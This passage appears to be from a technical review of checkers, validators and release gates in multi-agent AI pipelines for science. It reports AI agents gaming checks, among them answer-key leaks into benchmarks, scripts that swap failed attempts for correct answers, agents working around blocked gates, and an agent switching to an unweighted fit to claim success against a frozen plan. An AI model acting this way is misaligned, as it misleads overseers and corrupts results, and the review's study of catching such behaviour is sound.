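BioMaster completed 47 of 49 tasks, compared with 24 for a single agent with the same reference material. A task counted as complete if at least one of up to five attempts succeeded. An attempt succeeded if a bioinformatician found the workflow appropriate, the software finished and every step produced valid, non-empty files. Su and colleagues state that this test did not assess the accuracy of the results.

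It also does not show what the check agent contributed. The single agent lacked both a check agent and a debug agent, and the ablation removed only the debug agent. In a cancer-genetics workflow, the full system succeeded at finding variants in 80% of runs, while the version without a debug agent never reached that stage. But the debug agent handles visible errors, such as a failed program or an empty file.

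Two failures with other language models suggest how limited the check was:

- With Qwen3-30B, a small open model, an early step in a study of how DNA folds produced an empty or invalid file. Later steps failed, and the agents at first blamed missing software. Su and colleagues say elsewhere that BioMaster "reliably prevented" such files, which doesn't fit this case. A line of code that tests the file size would have caught an empty file.
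- With GPT-OSS-120B, one step wrote a gene list that mixed several naming systems and both mouse and human identifiers. The next script expected only one system. The list was a valid, non-empty file, so it passed, but many genes could not be matched.

In a user study, five people without training in bioinformatics used BioMaster to group cells and find differences in gene activity. Their groupings matched an expert's with a median score of about 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. The mismatches came mainly from settings such as filter thresholds, not from failed steps, so the check agent had no failures to flag.

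Su and colleagues repeated four kinds of BioMaster analysis by hand and got similar results. In the DNA-folding study, the correlation exceeded 0.99 on every chromosome. They say that detecting subtle analytical and biological errors is outside the system's scope and remains the expert's responsibility.

### A checker that rewrites the work

Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of having a model check a plan in *AutoLabs*, which turns a chemist's description of an experiment into a protocol for a liquid-handling robot. The protocol lists steps such as adding a salt to certain vials, heating them and stirring. The model checks the plan before the robot starts, when a mistake wastes only tokens.

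In a guided self-check, the model goes through separate questions about common mistakes, such as whether the protocol uses the right array of vials and whether each chemical has its own addition step. In an unguided self-check, the model receives its original instructions, the whole conversation and the finished protocol, and looks for any mistake. It returns a yes or no on whether the protocol needs changes, its reasoning and a corrected version. The process repeats until the model finds nothing to change, up to five times.

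Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations that differed in the number of agents, the language model, access to calculation tools and the type of self-check. They ran each configuration ten times on five experiments, from simple calibration samples to a timed synthesis on two plates. They scored the steps with F1, which penalises both missing and unnecessary steps, and the chemical amounts with a normalised error, where 0 is perfect.

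According to the trade magazine R&D World, guided checks improved the procedure, while unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts but could add redundant steps for pouring in water. This is plausible, because a checklist about vials and formatting directs attention to the procedure, while a model that rereads the whole request may recalculate the amounts. However, the configuration with the lowest error in amounts (about 0.03) used guided checks along with several agents, calculation tools and a reasoning model, so the type of check was only one of several influences.

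The choice of language model mattered more. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini reduced the error in amounts by 75% for single agents and 83% for teams. Both models are now old, but one of GPT-4o's mistakes shows a general limit of self-checking. The user wanted ethylene carbonate at concentrations of up to 1% in a total volume of 500 microlitres, and said it would be supplied as a 1% solution. To reach 1%, almost all of the 500 microlitres must be that solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as pure ethylene carbonate, so 5 microlitres would seem enough, but the vial would then contain about a hundredth of the intended amount. If GPT-4o also checks the protocol, it is likely to misread the sentence again and confirm the calculation.

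AutoLabs's checker also edits the protocol, whereas NEXUS's QC agent only judges it. Editing saves a round of messages, but it lets a mistaken checker damage a correct protocol. The redundant water steps are a mild example. If the pipeline keeps both the original and edited protocols, a validator can at least compare the total amount of each chemical in them.

### When two checkers miss the same fault

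Like a second attempt at a step, a second checker helps less if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose that two checkers each miss 20% of faults and that the pipeline stops an artifact if either of them flags it. A fault gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens for 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of faults. More generally, for a miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the misses, the share is

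*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap because the same things mislead both checkers. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
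| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second still catches 80% of all faults, but only 40% of those the first missed. A less accurate second checker can therefore be the better choice. If it missed 40% of faults, but independently of the first, the pair would let through 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, of all faults instead of 12%.

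Adding independent checkers catches more faults, but it also produces more false alarms for people to review. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of sound artifacts, two independent ones will together flag 19%.

Using models from different developers is the simplest way to make them less likely to miss the same errors. NEXUS does this to some extent, since its agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its visual inspection on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Han and colleagues did not try GPT-5.2 as the inspector, so their results don't show how much using a different model helped. A different model also can't supply a unit convention that the documentation omits, as in the cosmology tests.

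In the BioMaster study, five language models from four developers scored the plans and scripts of competing systems. Their average score had a reliability of 0.70 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, which corresponds to roughly 0.32 to 0.70 for a single model. A similar panel would therefore probably give similar scores, but all five models may have overlooked the same mistakes.

A related problem is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text written by itself or a closely related model. This would matter most if a laboratory used the same model to write a result and to decide whether to release it. Self-preference should have had little influence on the ranking in the BioMaster study, because BioMaster and its competitors ran on the same OpenAI model.

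### Giving the checker different evidence

Two checkers that look at the same picture can miss the same fault even if they run on unrelated models. NEXUS's grid shows only nine slices through a brain, so a second vision-language model given the same grid would also miss a hole that lies between two slices. A program that compares the stripped image with the original scan might find the hole because it uses every point in both files.

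A checker's review also depends on what it has already read. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a team of agents that proposes and runs physics experiments. The agent that checks an experiment's feasibility receives the manuscript and a full description of the apparatus, but not the conversation in which another agent developed the idea. The final reviewers also start in new conversations and see only the manuscript.

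A reviewer that starts in a new conversation doesn't inherit the arguments that misled the author. But the final reviewers also don't receive the code or the raw data. They may notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers in the text, but they can't tell whether those numbers match the output file. It would make more sense to give reviewers of a deliverable the files but not the author's explanations.

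### Reading a paper and running its code

A large experiment in 2026 suggests how much the files matter. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 computational studies and reviewed each other's work on a shared server (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, *A Society of AI Scientists*, preprint). *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the preprint, concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code.

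One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees read only the text of a paper. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, the referees caught the flaw in 11. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though the corrected papers described the limitation. According to the agent that edited the journal, text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

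If the objections to corrected papers count as false alarms, the referees had a sensitivity of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 63%. At those rates, if 20% of a set of papers were flawed, about 22% of the papers the referees objected to would be flawed. Blocking every paper with an objection would therefore have been little better than blocking papers at random, although the test was small and some of the corrected papers may still have deserved criticism.

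The referees' criticisms were more useful as suggestions for tests. An editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the data that the authors had deposited:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Criticisms that overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Roughly half of the major criticisms did not overturn the conclusion, so rejecting a paper because of one would often have been a mistake. Of the 101 criticisms that did overturn a conclusion, 24 were labeled minor, and a pipeline that tested only major criticisms would have missed them.

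Reading the code also helped, even without running it. When the journal's referee panel paused because its credit had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting papers. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious discrepancy in each:

- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover;
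- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

After the editor's warning, another agent examined its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the test, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. A human reader would have had no reason to doubt the original figure.

Other agents recalculated main results from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that those numbers matched the files, but the files can still be wrong. Maier also reports that agents often misinterpreted correct numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in performance, and rerunning the calculation would give the same plot.

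Maier's verdict therefore needs a qualification. The tests show that criticisms are far more trustworthy once someone has tested them against the data. They don't show how many faults the agents missed when they ran code, because measuring that would require papers with known faults. Maier also reports that agents shared blind spots because many ran on the same family of models, with about two-thirds using Claude, but he gives no figure for the correlation. The experiment favoured this kind of checking, because most studies involved small language models, which are easier to rerun than a 54-hour brain-imaging pipeline.

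Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that the preprint has not been peer-reviewed and that the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened.

Two text-only AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with papers by people and gave the agents 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the people, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). But all 21 text-only judging set-ups that the study's researchers tested failed a basic check with scrambled words, so scores from such judges are weak evidence that the agents' experiments were sound.

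### Planting known faults

Developers can test a QC agent as they would a validator, by deliberately damaging good artifacts and counting how many it flags. The share of undamaged artifacts in the same batch that it flags is its false-alarm rate.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a careful test for agents that audit research reports. The researchers alter claims in finished reports and record which ones they changed, so a program can score the audit without anyone having to interpret it. The auditor works in a fresh, read-only environment without network access or memory of earlier runs. It judges the same altered reports with and without the trace of the research, so any difference in the score comes from access to the trace. The researchers caution that the alterations may not have been equally hard to detect in reports from different systems, which could by itself explain a higher score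 on one system's reports.

To test the brain-imaging pipeline, a developer could take 50 well-stripped scans and delete part of the frontal lobe from each. The damaged scans should enter before the outlier screen. If they go straight to the vision-language model, the test will measure how well the model recognises damage but not how often the screen withholds their images from the model. The set should include large brains, because their volume may still look normal after the deletion. Each batch should contain only a few damaged scans, because removing tissue from a third of the brains would change what counts as an outlier.

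A test with few planted faults gives only a rough estimate of the agent's sensitivity. If the agent catches 45 of 50, its true sensitivity is probably between about 79% and 96%. If it catches all 30 of 30, it may still miss up to about 10% of such faults.

Planted faults can also show whether a second checker is worth using. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 planted faults. If their misses were independent, they would have about 4 in common. If they have 12 in common, the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and replacing one checker with a different kind of check may help more than adding a third model.

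A deleted frontal lobe is cruder than most real damage, so an agent that catches it may still miss a brain outline that cuts a few millimetres into the cortex. Developers can make the test more realistic by adding faults people found in earlier runs, including ones the agent missed. They also need to mark every damaged file in the provenance record and remove it before training, or the test will put bad scans into the deliverable.

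## What happens after a check: stopping, containing, repairing and releasing results

A check only produces a finding, so if a quality-control agent rejects a skull-stripped scan but the alignment step reads the file anyway, the fault still reaches the result. The gate determines what happens after a check, and its rules affect how many wrong results the pipeline releases and how many correct ones it withholds.

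*ControlA* (Gueroudji, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conceptual framework for stopping agents' errors from spreading silently through scientific workflows. Acharya and colleagues summarise it as four requirements. Detection finds the error, containment keeps it away from other steps, recovery replaces the faulty artifact, and provenance records which artifacts depend on which. Validators and QC agents handle detection. The gate handles containment and recovery, and it needs provenance for both, because it can't block or rebuild everything that depends on a bad file without knowing which steps read that file.

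### The actions open to a gate

Suppose that one skull-stripped image feeds both a predicted diagnosis and a measurement of grey-matter volume, and that the aligned image in the diagnosis branch fails a check. The gate's rules can allow any of these actions:

| Action | Effect in this case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | All work ends, including the volume measurement | Sound results go to waste |
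| Block the branch | Only the diagnosis branch stops | The fault may be in the shared image |
| Retry | The alignment program runs again on the same image | The same fault may return |
| Use an approved alternative | A second alignment program, chosen in advance, runs instead | Someone has to have approved one |
| Recompute from approved inputs | The pipeline returns to the original scan and repeats every later step | It takes the most time |
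| Add a validator | Another check runs before any decision | Extra cost, and possibly a false alarm |
| Withhold | The diagnosis stays out of the results | The reader goes without it |
| Release | The diagnosis joins the list of usable results | It may still be wrong |
| Retract | A later notice marks a released diagnosis as invalid | Someone may already have used it |

Retrying a step makes sense if it failed for a temporary reason, such as a full disk. It rarely helps with a scientific fault, because the same program with the same input usually makes the same mistake. In development runs for *Structure Before Intelligence*, repeating a step with the failed checks attached repaired only 7 of 48 invalid artifacts. Switching to an approved alternative repaired 8 of 9, and recomputing from approved inputs repaired all 51. The last two success rates are inflated because Acharya and colleagues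 made sure every planted fault had an approved route to a correct result.

Blocking a branch also requires deciding what counts as a dependency. If a validator opens an image to inspect it, the image doesn't depend on the validator. Acharya and colleagues therefore record inspections separately, so a block spreads from an artifact only to the steps that use its content.

### A handoff in four phases

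A gate matters most before an irreversible step, such as publishing a dataset. Once the dataset has a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers cite, people may download and use the data before anyone finds an error.

Guan, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management*, describe EnviSmart, a university system whose agents prepare and publish environmental data. They designed it to turn silent failures into loud ones that halt the work before publication. Whenever one agent hands work to another, the handoff goes through four phases:

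1. **Prepare.** The sending agent packages its files with their provenance.
2. **Validate.** The receiving agent or a separate validator tests the package. For data from Florida, for example, code checks that every latitude lies between 24.5 and 31 degrees.
3. **Approve.** The system records the findings. If a check has failed, it blocks the handoff and escalates the case.
4. **Commit.** Approved files become inputs to the next stage, and unapproved files go into quarantine.

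The agents also have different permissions. Validators can read files but not change them, and only the publishing agents can write to public repositories. A data-processing agent that ignored a failed check still couldn't publish the file.

The team first used a single agent, without these handoffs, for an archive of 849 ecological datasets. One developer and two collaborators spent several weeks on it and reviewed the output of nearly every step because they couldn't otherwise tell which intermediate results to trust. The team then used the full system for SF2Bench, a collection of flood-related measurements from 2,452 monitoring stations over 39 years. One researcher published its 8,557 files in about two days and intervened mostly at the handoffs.

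During the second project, an agent took the stations' positions from the wrong data fields. Its map files were in a valid format, but the stations appeared bunched together. The first spatial check found the error, which affected all 2,452 stations, and the gate blocked publication. The agent that had made the files identified the cause and regenerated five of them. The publishing agent then checked the new coordinates before publishing. The repair took 80 minutes, and no user saw the faulty map.

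This incident is good evidence that the gate worked once, when it mattered. The comparison between the two projects is weaker evidence because their data differed and the second project reused procedures from the first. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a controlled comparison.

They also report that agents found none of four errors in their own output, while the same language model found all four when it acted as an auditor. They credit the separation of roles, but the auditor also had instructions about what to check at each handoff. The perfect score may also result from how the team counted errors. If they learned of these four only through the audits, the auditor would necessarily have found them all. The incidents they list include only two distinct errors, the wrong coordinates and a file in the wrong place.

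### Comparing gates on the same faults

Comparing gates fairly requires running them on the same faults and knowing the correct results. Acharya and colleagues did this with two small workflows, each with one shared step followed by two branches of three steps, and each branch ends in a deliverable. The first workflow uses a published table of accuracy scores for 28 ways of finding genetic variants. One branch averages the scores for different settings, and the other ranks all 28 methods. The second workflow simulates an epidemic at two transmission rates with the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people.

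They created 60 test cases, five per workflow in each of six families:

- **Clean:** there is no fault.
- **Benign:** the input differs harmlessly, for instance in its units.
- **Silent error:** one deliverable is wrong, but no mandatory check fails.
- **Stale input:** a step uses an outdated version of a file.
- **Shared ancestor:** a fault in a shared step or input makes both deliverables wrong, but no mandatory check fails.
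- **Late invalidation:** a notice that a source is wrong arrives during the run or after release.

The 60 cases required 120 deliverables, and the faults affected 55 of them. Separate oracles checked the results after each run. The oracle for the table recalculated the answers exactly from its own copy, while the one for the epidemic used mathematical formulas instead of repeating the simulation. The software that ran the gates had no access to the oracles' findings.

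Acharya and colleagues ran several gate policies on every case. The most informative are:

- **Halt** runs every check and stops the whole run at the first blocking failure.
- **Contain** runs every check but stops only the affected branch.
- **Rules** runs the mandatory checks and follows a fixed sequence of repairs when one fails.
- **Risk-Lineage** estimates the chance that a result is invalid from checks on the result and its ancestors. Depending on the estimate, it adds validators, repairs, releases or withholds.
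- **Validate-All** is Rules with every optional validator added wherever the workflow allows it.

| Policy | Valid deliverables (of 120) | Invalid among released | Validators added | Mean cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 48 | 0 of 48 | 0 | 13.00 |
| Contain | 64 | 0 of 64 | 0 | 15.50 |
| Rules | 83 | 37 of 120 | 0 | 11.07 |
| Risk-Lineage | 100 | 0 of 106 | 248 | 19.65 |
| Validate-All | 112 | 0 of 119 | 359 | 25.17 |

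Costs are in the benchmark's own units. Halt and Contain add no validators because they run every check from the start.

Blocking only the affected branch (Contain) instead of the whole run (Halt) saved 16 valid deliverables. In the ten cases with a silent error in one branch, Contain released the sound deliverable from the other branch every time, while Halt released it twice. Neither policy could save any deliverables when the fault was in a step that both branches depended on.

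The Rules policy was the cheapest and produced more valid results than Contain, but almost a third of the deliverables it released were wrong. It repaired every stale input because the software could identify them from the provenance record. The 30 deliverables with silent or shared errors passed all the mandatory checks, so no repair began.

Validate-All, which added every validator, released no wrong results. It also produced more valid results, because a failed check now led to a repair, but it cost more than twice as much as Rules.

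Risk-Lineage used 31% fewer validators than Validate-All and cost 22% less, but released 12 fewer valid deliverables. It is unclear whether its risk estimates helped place the validators well. A variant that placed about as many validators at random released 101 valid deliverables and 3 invalid ones, and 60 cases are too few to distinguish this from Risk-Lineage's result.

A gate can also have a perfect safety record because it releases very little. Another policy, Risk-Local, estimated a result's risk without looking at its ancestors. It never released a wrong result, but in the table workflow it released only 2 of 60 deliverables and withheld all 20 from the clean and benign cases.

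### When a result is safe enough to release

A gate that estimates risk needs a threshold. Acharya and colleagues derive theirs from the costs of two mistakes. Withholding a deliverable costs 30 units, which is the budget of 60 for a run divided by its two deliverables. Releasing an invalid one costs five times as much, 150 units, plus the same 30, because the reader still has no valid result. If *p* is the probability that the result is invalid, the expected costs are:

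- release: (150 + 30) × *p*
- withhold: 30

Releasing is cheaper when 180*p* is less than 30, so the threshold is

*p** = 30 / (150 + 30) = 1/6 ≈ 17%

Suppose that a result has a 30% chance of being invalid. That is too risky to release, but a validator can change the estimate. In development runs, the validators flagged 84% of invalid results and no valid ones. An invalid result therefore passes with a probability of 0.16, while a valid one always passes. After a pass, the risk is

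(0.3 × 0.16) / (0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7) ≈ 6%

and the gate can release the result.

The threshold depends only on how much worse a wrong result is than a missing one. If a wrong result is *r* times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). For a medical diagnosis, a laboratory might set *r* at 20 instead of 5, which would lower the threshold from about 17% to just under 5%. A result with a 6% risk of being wrong would then need another check.

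The size of the penalties for wrong or missing results, relative to the penalty for running a check, also matters. Acharya and colleagues originally set the penalties at 10 for a wrong release and 2 for a missing result, which gives the same threshold of 1/6. But running a validator also carried a penalty of about 2, so it was never worth running one to avoid withholding a result. When they tested the risk policies with these original penalties, the policies released nothing.

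### When evidence arrives late

In one development case, the working copy of the table had swapped labels for one program's results with 50 and with 100 extra DNA letters around each target region. No mandatory check could detect the swap. All seven steps ran, and the report listed 50 as the best setting before a correction to the table arrived.

The software used the provenance record to mark the table and all six artifacts built from it as invalid. It then rebuilt the table from the corrected source and repeated the six later steps, which changed the best setting to 100. The second pass used as many resources as the first, but the pipeline released no results affected by the error.

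If a correction arrives after release, the gate can only retract the result. In the benchmark, correction notices identified the step but not which version of its output was faulty. Under Validate-All, the software therefore retracted seven valid results that it had built after replacing the faulty version. Without these retractions, Validate-All would have delivered 119 of 120 results.

### Faults that suit the validators

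The zeros in the table partly reflect the study's design. The same team planted the faults and wrote the validators, and it accepted a silent-error case only if no mandatory check raised an alarm and at least one optional check did. Rules was therefore bound to miss these errors unless it added validators, and a policy that ran every check was bound to get a warning. A real pipeline also has faults that no validator detects. The validators raised no false alarms during development, which makes running every check look better than it would if sound results sometimes failed.

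Rules was also a weak baseline. It was supposed to add validators when a mandatory check used half of its permitted error, but this never happened. Comparing only Rules and Risk-Lineage would have suggested that the risk model prevented the incorrect releases. Validate-All, which Acharya and colleagues added after seeing the results, shows that the extra validation was enough to prevent those releases.

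They also tested versions with a language model and found no benefit, but the model had little opportunity to help. In one role, it chose repairs from a short menu. In the other, it reviewed results before release, but it received only those with no failed check or other open problem, and it was prompted to approve exactly those. It approved all 846 results, including 44 invalid ones for each of the three models they tried. With an earlier prompt, the reviewer had answered "uncertain" whenever optional validators hadn't run, and in a trial with Rules, no results were released.

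The reviewer exercised little judgment in either case, so its approvals are weak evidence about model reviewers in general. The menu role is more informative. Under Risk-Lineage, poor repair choices by the model Gemma 3 reduced the number of valid deliverables from 100 to 84, but caused no wrong releases because the gate still blocked invalid results.

### A company's case against stopping runs

*Research-Native by Construction* describes AFS, a platform for research agents. An earlier version of AFS ran quality checks after each agent finished and ended the run if a check failed, a common design that the company behind AFS has since abandoned. In 324 transcripts of the company's own projects, the developers found 87 sequences in which a check failed. Agents later corrected the problem in 11 of them (13%), and in the other 76 the check never passed again. The writing agent completed none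 of its 17 runs under this system. The developers conclude that such a "verdict layer" is a dead end because ending a run can't change what has already happened.

These are internal figures from one company, and they don't show how many of the 76 rejected outputs were actually wrong. Without that number, we can't tell how often the gate correctly blocked wrong outputs that nobody could repair and how often a faulty check rejected sound ones.

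The developers' examples suggest that some checks were poor. One check ended any run whose paper cited fewer than five recorded claims. An agent could satisfy it by scattering five references through the text, while a short paper with three good ones failed. Others read a report that the agent had written about its own work. Another tested whether an agent had permission for a dangerous command, but only after the command had run.

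The figures are therefore evidence against poor checks and against ending a run with no way to repair what failed, but not against gates in general. The benchmark with planted faults supports this interpretation. Halt and Validate-All both used the full set of checks, and neither released an invalid result. But Validate-All could repair what failed, and it delivered 112 valid results, compared with 48 for Halt.

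AFS's developers also kept gates that can block work, but moved them to earlier points. The old checks now send their findings to a reviewing agent instead of blocking.

### Refusing work before it starts

In AFS, an experiment can't start until the project has a plan that states what would count as an answer. The plan is frozen, meaning that agents can't change it without leaving a record. Refusing to start an experiment wastes almost no work, whereas a check at the end might reject hours of it. Interest in such limits extends beyond one company. *Execute Strictly* (Strickland, 2026) reports interviews with 18 experts in industrial research, who wanted tightly constrained execution but also the freedom to direct the work in conversation.

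AFS also has gates for saving a file and for declaring it final. Checks on a file's structure belong at the saving stage, because an agent can't work without saving but could avoid a later check by never declaring anything final. A refusal message lists every failed condition at once, along with how to proceed.

In AFS, a writing agent reported that it had too little material for a paper. Because the report was a proper output, the software recorded the run as complete, and the supervisor agent assigned the same task again. To prevent such repetition, AFS now computes a fingerprint of all the project's artifacts except those of the blocked agent. If neither the fingerprint nor the agent's inputs have changed, a gate blocks the restart and lists three options: change the material, change the inputs or ask a human.

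Strict gates can also block good work. In one project, an agent recorded evidence for twelve commitments in the frozen plan but put a question number in front of each commitment's name. The software accepted only exact matches, so it found none and later blocked the writing agent from starting. The developers now give agents the exact names in advance and repeat them in the message an agent gets when it is blocked. Agents sometimes look for another way to do what a gate has blocked, so the software has to enforce a rule everywhere an agent could break it.

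In one 131-minute project, securing the evidence after the results were ready took 27 minutes, and review, writing and coordination took another 30. The developers haven't yet measured how much more reliable this work makes the results.

A frozen plan also protects a conclusion only if someone checks the conclusion against the plan. AFS agents once estimated the critical temperature of the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet for which physicists know the exact answer. Their plan specified a weighted fit and required the estimate to be within two standard errors of that answer. In the first full draft, the agents claimed success based on an unweighted fit, which gave an estimate 1.2 standard errors away. The weighted estimate was 2.8 standard errors away, outside the limit. The reviewing agent missed the switch in four rounds before a human noticed it, and the agents then reversed their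 conclusion.

### Letting code decide which findings to report

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses code to hold brain-imaging agents to a frozen plan. A gate at the end of the study determines which findings the agent may report. Such a gate matters because even a correct calculation can support a false finding. For example, if one hospital scanned most of the patients and another scanned most of the healthy people, a difference between the scanners can look like an effect of the disease.

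A language model first turns the research question into an analysis plan. The plan specifies the expected effect, the groups of people, the variables to adjust for, the number of tests and the gates' thresholds. The software locks the plan before it reads any outcome data. Code then runs the analysis and applies five gates:

| Gate | A finding passes if |
|---|---|
| Search history | It stays significant after correction for every test the agent tried |
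| Confounds | The analysis adjusts for any site, scanner, field strength or software version linked to the groups |
| Power | The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a modest effect |
| Stability | At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree |
| Replication | The effect is significant and in the same direction in every replication group |

Before they see the results, researchers choose one of three standards, named Screen, Replicate and Full. Screen requires the search-history and confound gates, Replicate adds the replication gate, and Full requires all five gates. The language model may draft the summary, but the software discards any number that differs from the analysis record.

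Wei and colleagues tested the gates on 150 deliberately flawed claims. Some came from comparing groups at different sites, some were the best of many tests, and some were based on random diagnoses. They also collected real claims and labelled them as supported or unsupported by published research. Language models assessed the literature, and experts made the final decision.

The comparison includes a single GPT-5.5 judge, a panel of three GPT-5.5 reviewers with prompts from the NeuroClaw agent, and a fixed rule from the VERITAS system. A simpler filter accepts any effect that is significant in the expected direction in every group.

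| Method | Share of the 150 flawed claims accepted | Supported claims accepted (of 31) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS rule | 38% | 20 | 6 |
| Single GPT-5.5 judge | 29% | 17 | 3 |
| Significance filter | 28% | 16 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 panel | 23% | 15 | 2 |
| CONFIRM-Screen | 3% | 19 | 6 |
| CONFIRM-Replicate | 1% | 15 | 2 |
| CONFIRM-Full | 0% | 15 | 2 |

Almost all of CONFIRM's advantage over the GPT-5.5 judge comes from site confounds, a decisive flaw that a simple rule caught every time. The judge accepted nearly all of the 42 claims with this flaw, although its prompt included the link between site and group. Of the other 108 flawed claims, it accepted only about 2, while CONFIRM-Screen accepted about 5.

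The rule had an advantage on those claims because Wei and colleagues had built them to violate it. On the real claims, CONFIRM-Full performed about as well as the significance filter, though 46 claims are too few to reveal a small difference.

In tests that removed one gate at a time, Full accepted 24 percentage points more of the flawed claims without the confound gate and 26 points more of the unsupported real claims without the replication gate. Removing any other gate changed little, partly because a weak finding often fails several gates at once.

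Full is also strict. In a larger set of 51 supported claims, it withheld 30, and 26 of those 30 had failed to replicate. Some of these published effects may be false, but a real effect can also miss the significance threshold by chance. If a real effect has an 80% chance of reaching significance in each of two groups, it will do so in both only 64% of the time.

Data the gates had not yet used provide better evidence. Of 65 claims that Full had confirmed, 41 (63%) passed the replication gate again on new data, compared with 22 of 144 withheld claims (15%). Confirmed claims were thus about four times as likely to pass, although more than a third of them failed.

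Adding Full as a gate on the GPT-5.5 panel reduced the share of flawed claims accepted from 23% to zero. Every supported claim that the panel had accepted still passed.

CONFIRM also lets the agent repair withheld claims. In one example, the claim was that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain are larger in older people. The gate withheld it because different versions of the imaging software had processed the scans, and the analysis didn't adjust for the version, which was linked to age. The diagnosis identified this variable and listed what the agent couldn't change, including the question, the data and the thresholds. The agent proposed three revisions. A validator rejected one because it restricted the ages in a way the search didn't allow. The other two adjusted for the software version, passed every gate and held up on new data.

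Each attempt makes the significance test stricter, because the correction counts all the analyses tried so far. An agent therefore can't simply keep trying until something passes by chance. When Wei and colleagues had an agent revise the 150 flawed claims, none of its 10,716 attempts passed.

They also measured how much the diagnosis helps. GPT-5.5 revised the same 215 withheld claims with three kinds of feedback:

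| Feedback | Revisions that passed every gate | Share of those tested on new data that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim had failed | 49 | 7% |
| The model's own critique | 54 | 9% |
| CONFIRM's diagnosis | 70 | 17% |

Even with the diagnosis, only 11% of the withheld claims gained a revision that passed, close to the 13% of failed checks that AFS agents later corrected. AFS's developers took their figure as a sign of a broken gate, but a low correction rate is evidence against a gate only if the results it blocks are sound. Of the 144 withheld claims that Wei and colleagues tested on new data, 122 also failed to replicate there, and rewriting the analysis shouldn't rescue a false claim.

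CONFIRM's automatic search for confounds covers only site, scanner, field strength and software version. Its gates also use measurements that earlier steps took from the images. A skull-stripping program might, for example, remove more tissue from older brains than from younger ones. If the scans of both the original and replication groups went through that program, the same false link between age and brain volume would appear in both, and the claim could pass all five gates.

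## Passing conflicts to a supervisor or a human

Fixed rules can settle only the cases that someone foresaw, so other conflicts need to go to a supervisor or a human. In the brain-imaging pipeline, for example, one agent may reject an alignment that another accepts, or two hospital records may give different ages for the same patient.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Escalation helps only if the recipient has knowledge or authority that the agents at that step lack. If one record gives a patient's age as 64 and another as 46, a supervisor agent can only guess which is right, but the clinic can look up the date of birth. The table applies this to five common triggers for escalation.

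| Trigger | Who should decide | Evidence to send |
|---|---|---|
| The agents have used up their repair attempts | The supervisor, if an approved alternative remains; otherwise an expert in that kind of data | Each attempt with its settings and error log, and the last input that passed its checks |
| The QC agent and a specialist agent disagree | The supervisor can order another method; a person decides if that fails too | The file, both findings, and the pictures or measurements behind them |
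| Two data sources conflict | Someone who knows where both sources came from | Both records with their versions and dates, and the results that depend on the choice |
| The question is ambiguous | The person who asked it | The possible readings, and how each would change the analysis |
| The next step is irreversible | A named person with authority over the release or the instrument | The exact files, any open warnings, and what the step will affect |

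The supervisor agent shouldn't settle every dispute itself. If it runs on the same model as the agents that disagree, it may share their mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

The supervisor may also have caused the problem. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that ran X-ray measurements on films of nanoparticles under one scientist's direction. In each of three sessions, the lead agent introduced between 45% and 61% of the errors that someone later corrected. It also sent about 70% of the messages, so it had the most opportunities to make mistakes.

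Whoever decides a dispute needs the underlying files as well as a summary. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a test in which 25 of the 50 claims in a report were altered. The auditing agent reached an F1 score of 0.97 with the full trace of the research. With only the report, it scored 0.27, which means it missed at least two-thirds of the changes.

But the decisive fact can still be hard to find in a complete trace. In the records of Kosmos, another research system, only three of six audits detected that a report had changed a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. The relevant summary did not include the true value, only a reference to the file that contained it. An escalated case should therefore begin with the picture or number in dispute and link to everything else.

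### A disputed alignment

Suppose that an alignment program leaves one person's brain 8 millimetres too far forward. By the ellipsoid formula used earlier, the brain still overlaps the template by about 93%, so it passes a validator that requires 90%. The dispute then runs as follows:

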